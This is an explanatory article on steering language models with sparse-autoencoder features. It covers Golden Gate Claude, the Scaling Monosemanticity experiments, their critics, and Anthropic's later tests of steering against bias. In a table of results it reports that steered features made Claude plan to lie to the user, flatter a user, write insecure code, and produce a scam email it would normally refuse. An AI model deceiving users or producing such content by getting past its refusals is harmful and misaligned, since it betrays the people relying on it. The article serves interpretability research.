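# Feature steering from Golden Gate Claude to tools for open models

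## What is feature steering, and how is it done?

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers first train a second, much simpler network to split the model's internal state into many components called features, many of which match a recognisable subject such as a bridge, a programming error or flattery. They then set one feature to an unusually high or low value, which shifts the model's text towards or away from that subject. The user's prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of the chatbot Claude that Anthropic put online in May 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Researchers elsewhere have since tried the method on models whose weights anyone can download, chiefly Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

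### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, 26 in the smallest Gemma 2 model and 42 in the middle one. For each token, the model carries a vector from layer to layer, which in models of this size is a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass anything on to later ones. One layer usually contributes only a small part of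 the sum, so an error in that part does limited harm, whereas a large error in the stream itself harms everything downstream. Because changes to the stream affect all later layers, it is also a good place to intervene deliberately.

Information also moves only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) compares a sentence about a bar that closes at four with one about a bar made of metal. The model cannot distinguish the two meanings at the word "bar" because the words that settle the meaning come later. Changing the activation at one token can therefore affect later tokens but not earlier ones.

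### From neurons to features

It is hard to tell what an activation represents by studying the model's neurons, the single computing units inside its layers, one at a time, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of the time, and found the neurons much harder to interpret. An automated comparison of 100 neurons with 100 features gave the same result. Most of the features they checked also didn't closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

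The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model with more concepts than dimensions can therefore give each concept its own direction, with a little overlap, and each neuron then plays a part in many concepts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls superposition a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity. That caution is fair, since even Templeton and colleagues, whose whole method depends on the idea, concede that it "still isn't that tested".

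A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values f(x), and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are what the SAE learns in training. The function σ sets negative values to zero (in some designs small positive ones too), so a feature value never falls below zero. Written out, the decoder's output is a weighted sum:

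x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here dᵢ, the i-th column of W_dec, is the direction of feature i in the residual stream, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that feature is present. For the Gemma SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues trained the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the number of features with a value above zero, multiplied by λ. Without the second term, the network could use thousands of features at once for every token. The penalty makes it use only a few, in the hope that those few will mean something. The Gemma version counts the active features, but for Claude, Templeton and colleagues summed the feature values, each multiplied by the length of its direction. This sum is known to make the SAE underestimate the values of active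 features.

Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A drawback of size was that roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. The SAEs for Gemma 2 have from about 16,000 to about a million features.

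The directions an SAE finds don't come with names. A common way to name them, described by Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an interactive introduction from Google, is to collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. To check the label, researchers can give it to a second language model and score how well that model predicts where the feature will be active, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does. Many of the labels that users of open models see come from Neuronpedia, a free website for browsing and steering features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts for *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, from Neuronpedia. They note that fairly small OpenAI models wrote most of the labels, and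 that the labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas.

A label based on the texts that most activate a feature describes what switches the feature on, but not how it affects the output when someone forces it up. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give an example from Qwen, Alibaba's open model. One feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the texts that most activated it. Without steering, the model put such a disclaimer into 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Steering the feature strongly upwards reduced that rate to zero. At half that strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. Templeton and colleagues used steering partly because a feature could respond to a subject every time and still have no function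 in the model. Changing the feature and watching the output shows whether it has one.

### One steering step

Templeton and colleagues used clamping, which sets a feature to a fixed value whatever the input. Let d be the feature's direction and a its target value, and from here on let f(x) be the value of this one feature. A steering program does the following for each token at the chosen layer.

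1. Read the activation x from the residual stream.
2. Run x through the encoder to get the full list of feature values, f(x) among them.
3. Decode the list to get x̂, and keep whatever the SAE failed to capture, e = x − x̂.
4. Go back to the list and overwrite f(x) with a, leaving every other feature alone.
5. Decode the edited list.
6. Add e to the result.
7. Put the new vector x' in place of x and let the remaining layers run as usual.

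Most of this cancels out. The edited list differs from the original in a single entry, and the decoder only adds things up, so step 5 gives x̂ + (a − f(x))d. Adding e, which is x − x̂, removes x̂ again and leaves

x' = x + (a − f(x))d

Clamping therefore adds the feature's direction d to the residual stream, scaled by the difference between the target value a and the feature's current value. The encoder never produces a negative value, but a researcher can choose a negative a, which pushes the activation in the direction opposite to d. Setting a to zero removes the feature.

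Step 6 is easy to overlook. If the SAE accounts for 65% of the variance, a program that left out e would discard the other 35% at every token, and the model would run on a damaged signal even if nobody changed a feature. In their simplified account, Hussein and colleagues replace the activation with the edited reconstruction and do not mention the error. A tool built to that description would mix the SAE's errors with the effects of steering.

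Additive steering is simpler. It ignores the feature's present value and adds a fixed amount:

x' = x + ad

This needs no encoder, only the direction d. Wu and colleagues used it for their main SAE results, with clamping as a side experiment.

Suppose, for example, that the activation has norm (length) 15, d has length 1, and the feature has a natural value of 1 at this token. Clamping the feature to 8 adds 7d to the activation. Adding 8 to the feature instead adds 8d, which brings its value to about 9. The encoder computes this value with its own weights, which may not line up exactly with d, so adding 8d may raise it by slightly more or less than 8. Neither change is small. If the activation's component along d is also 1, clamping lengthens the vector only from 15 to about 17 but turns it by about 24 degrees.

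Most features are naturally at zero at most tokens, and there clamping a feature to 8 has the same effect as adding 8 to it. The two operations differ when the text is about the feature's subject, because the feature is then already active. If its natural value is 12, clamping to 8 lowers it by 4, while adding 8 raises it to about 20. A steered model soon produces text about that subject itself, so the choice can matter more as an answer goes on. Experiments on Gemma and Llama have given conflicting results about which operation works better.

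Experiments also differ in which tokens they steer. Templeton and colleagues steered at every token, including the user's prompt, whereas *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* steered only the tokens that the model generated. Feature directions overlap slightly, so a push along one also moves its neighbours. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) puts this side effect at roughly the size of the push times the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. At a similarity of 0.2, adding 8 to one feature shifts the other by about 1.6.

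### Four scales for one push

"Strength 8" means little without its unit, and the literature has several. Suppose that the highest value the feature in the example ever reached on a reference set of texts, its maximum activation, was 4. Adding 8 then looks like this:

| Scale | Adding 8 in the example | Needed for conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 8 | The norm of activations at that layer |
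| Multiple of maximum activation | 2 | The feature's maximum, and the texts behind it |
| Fraction of the activation's norm | 0.53 | The norm, and the tokens behind the average |
| A vendor's own scale | Whatever number the product shows | The vendor's conversion rule |

The raw coefficient is the number that multiplies a direction of length 1. It does not carry over between models, because their activations differ enormously in size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average norms, at the layers they steered, of about 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they used coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. Lieberum and colleagues found that norms can vary by orders of magnitude even between layers and sites of their Gemma models. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in Gemma 2 9B to raw values between 100 and 575, while *Stable and Steerable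 Sparse Autoencoders* used a fixed 5 for its own models, but these figures alone don't show which steered more strongly.

Templeton and colleagues give strengths as multiples of a feature's maximum activation, so "5" means five times the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data. Wu and colleagues similarly multiply a "steering factor" by a maximum taken from Neuronpedia. This unit adjusts for some features tending to have higher activations than others. But it doesn't show how large the change is relative to the rest of the activation, since at the same strength a feature with a high maximum makes up a larger share of the residual stream than one with a low maximum.

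Dividing the push by the activation's norm answers that question. On this scale, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's largest coefficients are about 0.63 for Qwen, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.29 for Llama, a far narrower spread than 1,000 against 10. The ratio still depends on which tokens the norm is averaged over. They averaged over the prompt, but Qwen's answer tokens had a lower average norm, about 840, and the same push of 1,000 is 1.19 times that.

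Commercial services may add their own scale. A slider from −1 to 1, for example, could correspond to any of the other three scales, and its values can't be interpreted outside the product unless the vendor publishes the conversion.

### Other ways to change a model, and the question of access

Prompting puts the request into the text. Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to bring in the concept, then placed it before the user's question. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples and changes its weights, so the change applies every time the model runs. Feature steering edits the model's activations, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged, and lasts only as long as the program keeps editing them.

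Feature steering is most similar to steering with a vector made from contrasting prompts. Researchers run the model on texts that show a concept and on texts that do not, average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other and add the difference to the residual stream. Feature steering adds a direction in the same way but gets it from an SAE, which finds directions without being told what to look for, whereas a contrast vector requires someone to choose a concept and supply examples. Templeton and colleagues made a rough comparison on seven concepts, chosen because feature steering had already worked on them. They built each contrast vector from only a few examples and tuned the steering strengths by hand. The contrast vectors did about as well as the features on two concepts and failed to steer usefully on the other five. The researchers acknowledge that contrast vectors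 made from more examples might do as well as features or better.

Prompting works through any chat window, but feature steering needs a program that can pause the model mid-computation, read the residual stream and write back a changed vector. Ordinary services that take in text and return text don't allow this. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model's weights and steer it, but outsiders can steer a closed model only if its owner builds a control for them. Claude 3 Sonnet is closed, and Templeton and colleagues withheld its size and left the units off some of their plots.

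Besides open weights, feature steering requires a trained SAE. To train their suite of SAEs for Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. They released the suite publicly, partly because outside researchers find it hard to build on SAEs for proprietary models. Google has since published a second suite for the Gemma 3 family, and the start-up Goodfire has released an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers sometimes use an SAE made for a different version of the model they are steering. Two of the three SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used came from the base version of a model, before its training as an assistant, and they applied them to the assistant version. Wu and colleagues did the same with Gemma 2 2B, since no SAE for the assistant version existed at the time.

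## What did Golden Gate Claude do, and how was it made?

Golden Gate Claude grew out of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on 21 May 2024, and the demo went online later that week. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, and the paper used the exact version customers were using at the time. Earlier work with SAEs had mostly used small models, and Anthropic's previous paper, eight months before, had used a model with a single layer. Templeton and colleagues set out to learn whether the method would work on a commercial model, which nobody knew. They steered features mainly to check that the labels were right, not to improve steering as a tool.

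The bridge feature came from the largest of the three SAEs. Only about 12 million of its 34 million features ever became active on the test sample. The smaller SAEs wasted less of their capacity, with 35% of features never becoming active in the 4-million-feature SAE and 2% in the 1-million-feature SAE.

Size mattered because only a large SAE has features for rare concepts. An SAE with N live features had about an even chance of containing a feature for a given concept if the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below 1/N, so a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even in the largest SAE, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

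### The bridge feature

The feature is labelled 34M/31164353, where 34M identifies the SAE and 31164353 is the feature's number within it. The texts that activate it most strongly are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activates more weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

The researchers usually found features like this one by giving the model a short prompt and looking at which features responded most strongly. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", this feature ranked first. The next strongest were a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The model's representation of the bridge was therefore spread over several features, and Anthropic steered one of them. The feature also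 responds to pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers showed the model an image of the bridge and excluded any feature that an image of Taylor Swift also activated, 34M/31164353 again ranked first.

The researchers tested the label in two ways. The first checked specificity, meaning whether the bridge is present in the text when the feature is active. They had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, grade about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text it was active on, a 2 that it was loosely related to that text or related to something nearby, a 1 that the connection was vague or lay elsewhere in the passage, and a 0 that it was irrelevant. The researchers checked some of the grades by hand. Strong activations almost always scored high, and the scores fell as the activations got weaker.

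They offer several explanations for that decline. A feature's strength may represent the model's confidence that a subject is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong.

In the second test, the researchers checked the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. This is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge, so they settled for a basic check. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature, so it evidently doesn't depend on the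 English name. But the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article is about as easy a case as one could choose, and the check doesn't measure how often the feature fails to activate when ordinary writing mentions the bridge.

### Turning features up and down

The researchers clamped features using the procedure described earlier, on every input and at every token position. According to the paper's appendix on methods, they mostly tried strengths between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation, and the strength needed for an interesting effect varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum, positive or negative, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

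It is odd that steering had to push the feature beyond its natural maximum, since a value recorded on a text entirely about the bridge might be expected to make the model write about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues suspect that a higher value is needed because a real text about the bridge activates many related features together, while steering raises only one, which has to make up for the others. They did not test this. Why Claude could still form sentences at ten times the maximum is a separate question, and the answer depends on how large the push is relative to the rest of the activation.

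When researchers set the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's summary of the paper gives the question as "what is your physical form?", and Claude usually answers that it has none. The prompt didn't need to mention the bridge. Researchers had labeled the feature using texts that naturally activated it, and the label correctly predicted what happened when they forced the feature up in a conversation where it was not active. This correct prediction is better evidence for the label than more examples of activating text would be.

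The researchers' examples with computer code are more informative because steering changed the model's answers as well as its choice of subject. One feature was active on a wide range of programming errors, from misspelt variables to division by zero, in several programming languages, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the researchers gave the model a correct function for adding two numbers and clamped this feature to 3 times its maximum, the model wrote an error message for a nonexistent error. They then misspelt a variable in the function, which would normally produce an error message, and clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. The model gave the result that the program would have produced without the mistake. When they also added the marker that opens a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, though this last result was sensitive to the exact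 wording of the prompt.

Another feature was active on functions that perform addition, including those that call another function to do the adding. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies its inputs, asked for the result with the inputs 1 and 2, and clamped the addition feature to 5 times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returns the sum. Making words like "sum" more likely would not readily explain the answer 3.

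The paper contains many more examples. Strengths here are multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

| Feature | Clamped to | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a program with a buffer overflow and never freed the memory it had reserved |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Hailed as a genius a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
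| Gender bias awareness | 5 | Used only female pronouns for a nurse and discussed the history of the profession |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email, which it normally refuses to do |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Revealed a word that it would normally claim to have forgotten |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |
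| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of itself |

The steering strength in the last row is well outside the usual range. The model's training as an assistant strongly discourages hate speech, and the output alternated between hate speech and condemnation of it, at one point calling its own text the work of "a deplorable bot". The researchers found this unnerving, partly because it looked to them like a kind of internal conflict. A less dramatic possible explanation is that the model, which reads back its own text as it writes, was condemning racist abuse as it normally does.

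All of these examples force a feature to a value that it never takes in normal use. They show that a feature's direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the feature does so at its natural strength. To test that, the researchers ran separate experiments in which they clamped one active feature at a time to zero and measured how the model's prediction of the next word changed. In one, they asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that did most to favour "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the intermediate steps a person might take. Across this prompt and one other, how active a feature was had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of removing it, so a feature can be highly active and still have little effect. The researchers call the Bryant example somewhat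 cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

### Twenty-four hours online

Users reached the public version by clicking a Golden Gate logo on Anthropic's regular chat site. Anthropic described it as a research demonstration and warned that it might behave in unexpected and jarring ways. It also posted a notice in the interface telling users not to expect reasonable responses. The company explained that it had not told the model to pretend to be a bridge or trained it further on texts about bridges.

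Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge in most replies, even when the question had nothing to do with it. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually said that it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge. These are Anthropic's own examples, and in all three the model still did what the user asked.

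*Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024) includes a request for names for a pet pelican and another for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The answer to the pelican request was usable, but the recipe was not. The first name on the list was "Golden Gate", on the grounds that the pelican shared the bridge's striking orange colour. The recipe's ingredients included a box of bricks and a gallon of seawater, one step called for a hot air balloon or a helicopter, and the finished product contained no pretzels and was a chocolate-coated bridge that pedestrians could still walk on. The response still had the form of a recipe, with a list of ingredients and numbered steps in roughly the right order for mixing, shaping, coating and drying.

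Another user, cited by Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, complained that the demo misread questions instead of only steering towards a topic, and wanted a slider for the clamped value. A different user liked the idea of a chatbot that is enthusiastic about a subject one wants to learn, but agreed that the demo was not useful for that at its fixed setting.

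Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change", which fairly describes the edit, since it moves the activation along a single direction. But the pretzel recipe shows that a narrow edit can have a broad effect. The model changed the subject to the bridge and also failed to give the user the recipe they asked for.

*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, presented selected answers from the demo to Claude 3 Opus as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis. Opus described fluent, correct grammar alongside confabulation, constant returns to the bridge, semantically related but wrong words, and the patient's lack of insight into its own identity. The diagnosis has little value because the answers were hand-picked and the framing led Opus to look for symptoms. But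 the pretzel recipe shows the same contrast between fluent sentences and broken content.

It is hard to judge from what users published whether the model could notice its own fixation. When one user asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, it replied that it was not, and that as an artificial intelligence it had no fixations, but the same answer mentioned the sight of the bridge and its iconic architecture. The denial reads like Claude's standard trained answer to a question about obsessions, with the steered subject mixed in. This is only one exchange, and no one systematically tested how often the demo acknowledged what it was doing.

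### Chosen examples and loose labels

Critics' first complaint was that Anthropic had hand-picked its examples. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had published ten predictions about Anthropic's paper on 5 May, before it came out. He gave a 95% chance that it would select some features that looked interpretable and test them by turning them up and down. He gave a chance of 25% or less to each of seven more demanding results, such as finding a harmful behaviour and repairing it. By his own count, he was right on all ten. He objected that Anthropic kept producing attractive demonstrations instead of showing that the method beats existing tools at a practical task.

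Mowshowitz thought this held the paper to an unreasonable standard, since Casper was asking whether the technique was better than the alternatives when Anthropic was asking whether it worked at all. But he too had the impression of some selection. One of the researchers assured him there had been none, and Mowshowitz gave them credit for publishing 3,000 randomly chosen features, 1,000 from each SAE.

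That defence answers only part of the complaint. Readers can use the random features to check whether typical features have a recognisable subject, but not how often steering a typical feature produces the behaviour its label suggests, because the steering examples did not come from a random sample. The paper states that the four features it uses to introduce the method, including the bridge feature, are not representative and were chosen for their straightforward interpretations.

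Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that critics and admirers were partly talking past each other. He thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen a model steered and assumed the idea was new. He praised the more abstract features and believed Sonnet was the largest model he had seen steered, but he called the advance a difference of degree.

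A second objection is that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only the feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares this to calling water "the drowning liquid". From Anthropic's own graph of specificity scores, the critic estimated by eye that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, all of them strong. In the median case, the text was irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's grading.

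The critic also pointed out that this matters a great deal for some uses and hardly at all for others. Someone who shuts a system down whenever its "code error" feature becomes active will get many false alarms, because the feature is often weakly active on things that aren't errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum avoids the range where the label fails, and the critic accepted that the bridge demo had shown what the feature does at very high values. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations have the most influence on the model, and a reply to the critique also said that removing small activations does less damage, though still some. The weak activations therefore leave a gap in the account of what the feature means, but they aren't a reason to doubt the bridge demo.

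The same critic also questioned whether different SAEs find the same features. Of 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest SAE, only 7 had a recognisable counterpart in the list from the largest. A commenter objected that the lists were probably incomplete and bet that a search of the full catalogue would find more matches, which the critic accepted as plausible. The count is therefore weak evidence, but it bears on how far the bridge example generalises, because steering a particular concept requires an SAE that contains it.

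### Missing measurements and undisclosed settings

Templeton and colleagues showed that some features in a large commercial model can cause behaviour that fits their labels, across subjects as different as landmarks, flattery and arithmetic. They did not report how many prompts they tried for each feature or what share of them worked, so their examples show that steering can work but not how often. They also didn't measure how steering affected the model's general ability, for instance by running a standard test before and after. Anthropic examined both questions in later measurements.

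Other gaps come from commercial secrecy. The figure of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Before training the SAEs, the researchers rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled D, the number of entries in the residual stream's vector. A typical activation therefore has a length of about √D. Guesses at D in the discussion of the critique ranged from about 8,200 to a ceiling of 30,000, which would give a typical length between about 90 and 173. Calculating the push's share of the activation would require the true D and the bridge feature's maximum on the same scale.

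The demo is less well documented than the paper. Anthropic's announcement says the company turned up the bridge feature, but not by how much. Commentators have assumed the paper's factor of 10, which may be right, but the paper reports that strength for its own example, not for the public chatbot. The announcement also doesn't say whether the company adjusted anything else to keep conversations readable. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude itself because Anthropic took the demo offline after about a day and kept the model's weights private.

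## What happened when Anthropic measured feature steering in Claude?

In October 2024, five months after the bridge demo, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, which tested steering on a practical problem, social bias in Claude's answers. The study again used Claude 3 Sonnet and its largest SAE. The researchers wanted to know whether steering shifts scores on standard tests as well as individual answers, whether it makes the model less capable, and whether the texts that activate a feature are enough to predict the effects of steering it.

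The researchers picked 29 features. Most concerned bias or politics, such as ageism, gender roles, racism, left-wing ideology and opposition to abortion. Several concerned neutrality or balance, and a few covered other subjects, such as Asian food. They ran every test on every feature, so they could also see effects on subjects unrelated to a feature's label.

The tests were these:

- MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, from law to chemistry, and measures general knowledge.
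- PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of biomedical papers, which the model answers with yes, no or maybe.
- BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Its bias score measures how far the answers follow stereotypes, in nine categories that include age, disability, gender identity and religion.
- Two sets of questions written by a language model ask for a stance on abortion or on immigration. The researchers counted the share of answers against each.

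The model answered each question 10 times at each setting, and the researchers estimated its probabilities from those samples. Reading the probabilities directly from the model would have been more exact but required engineering work that they did not do.

### The range in which ability held

The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20, a range they describe as arbitrary. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. PubMedQA accuracy was highest in a similar range, though the researchers say only that most of it was common to all the features. They call −5 to 5 the "sweet spot" and ran the bias and political tests within it.

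Anthropic's researchers were surprised that one usable range fitted every feature. The features may have seemed alike partly because the measurement was coarse. The researchers tested nine factors on MMLU, and if these were evenly spaced, they were 5 apart, with only −5, 0 and 5 inside the range. A feature that starts to do damage at 6 and one that starts at 9 would look the same. A multiple-choice test is also a lenient measure of damage, because a model has fewer chances to go wrong when picking a letter than when writing a page.

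The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024) gives an example of how steering damaged ordinary writing. Durmus and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering the feature for awareness of gender bias. At a steering factor of 0, the model gave six completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it gave one completion with "she" and wrote that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field but that many nurses are men. At 12, it greeted the user, ignored the sentence and rambled about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

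*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that steering the small open model Phi-3 Mini lowered its overall performance. The paper summarises the Claude result as reducing bias while lowering performance. This is harsher than Anthropic's reading, since Durmus and colleagues found little loss within the usable range.

### Is a factor of 5 the same as five times the maximum?

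Durmus and colleagues don't define the steering factor, but they refer readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the details of their method, and that paper used multiples of the maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues had also steered the feature from the nurse example on the same prompt, at five times its maximum, with much the same result. The two scales are probably the same, though neither source confirms it.

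The steering method may have changed between the two studies. Templeton and colleagues clamped features, whereas Durmus and colleagues describe adding a constant along the feature's direction. At a factor of 0, clamping would remove the feature, but adding nothing would leave the model unchanged. Durmus and colleagues treat 0 as the baseline, which fits addition better.

If the unit is the same, the bridge example, at 10, is outside the range in which steering the 29 features left the model's abilities intact. The bridge feature was not one of the 29, so its limit could have been different.

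### Bias scores

Steering the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased Claude's gender-identity bias score by 10%, although the label might lead a reader to expect less bias. The texts that activate the feature include remarks that female nurses outnumber male nurses about ten to one, and that most schoolteachers are women while most professors are men. Steering towards such text could easily lead a model to assume that a nurse is a woman. Durmus and colleagues similarly suggest that the steered model overemphasised gender, which counted as bias on the test.

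The same change to the feature increased the age-bias score by 13%, more than it increased the gender-bias score. The increase in age bias is an off-target effect because nothing in the feature's label or activating texts suggested it.

Two features, one for multiple perspectives and balance and the other for neutrality and impartiality, lowered bias scores in all nine categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. BBQ accuracy stayed level with this feature but fell slightly with the neutrality feature. The neutrality feature may make the model decline to choose even on BBQ questions that contain enough information to settle the answer, which would make it look less biased but also less accurate. The researchers did not test this explanation.

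These two features are the study's best evidence that steering could be useful. But the researchers noticed them among the results for 29 features, and the best results in any such group are partly due to luck. Testing the two features on a second set of questions would show how much of the improvement was real.

It is also unclear whether the BBQ percentages are percentage points or relative changes, and neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which. If the age-bias score began at 35%, a fall of 17 percentage points would take it to 18%, while a relative fall of 17% would take it to about 29%. The plotted scores run from 0% to 40%, which allows either reading. The changes are also measured over different steering ranges, from −5 to 5 for gender awareness and from 0 to 5 for multiple perspectives.

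### Political answers

The changes reported for the political tests are in percentage points. Steering the left-wing feature upwards took anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero, which the researchers call a decrease of 25%. The table gives the changes they report as the steering factor rises from −5 to 5.

| Feature steered | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
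| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Up 50 points | Up 21.6 points |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Down 47 points | Down 25 points |
| Political neutrality and independence | Up 18 points, from 32% to 50% | Up 24 points |
| Discrimination awareness | No figure in the text | Down 25 points |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | No figure in the text | Changed by 3.9 points |

The pro-life and left-wing features changed abortion answers a lot, in the directions their labels suggest. The labels did not predict the effects on immigration answers. The feature for immigrants taking jobs, the only one of the 29 specifically about immigration, hardly changed those answers, while the pro-life feature changed them more than five times as much.

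Sampling noise is unlikely to account for that gap. The percentages in the appendix's tables on prompting are all multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with 2,000 answers, or 10 samples for each of 200 questions. If the steering tests used the same questions, the standard error on a change between two settings is at most about 1.6 points. The 3.9-point change may then be a small real effect, and the 21.6-point change is far too large to be sampling noise.

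Durmus and colleagues suggest that the concepts behind the features are correlated. In American politics, opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together, so a model trained on political text would likely learn to link them. On this view, the feature might represent something closer to "conservative" than its label indicates, or later layers might connect the two positions.

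The researchers interpreted the rise to 50% on abortion as a sign of neutrality, but a model that answered a two-option question at random would also score about 50%. MMLU accuracy held up at these steering strengths, so the model could probably still follow a question, but it may have become indifferent to the two options without weighing the views behind them. Written answers would help distinguish neutrality from indifference.

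### Prompting had similar side effects

In a small comparison, the researchers left the model unsteered and gave it a political position in the prompt instead. They wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. In one, they told the model that it generally opposed abortion but might accept it when the mother's life was at risk. They then asked the model both sets of questions.

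| Position in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
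| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65% | 24.2% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85% | 51.9% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Anti-abortion answers moved by 70 points between the most effective prompts on each side, compared with 50 points when steering the pro-life feature. The abortion prompts also moved immigration answers by up to 35 points. The spillover was about half the intended effect for the prompts and somewhat less than half for the feature. The link between abortion and immigration seems to be part of the model, and both prompting and steering can trigger it.

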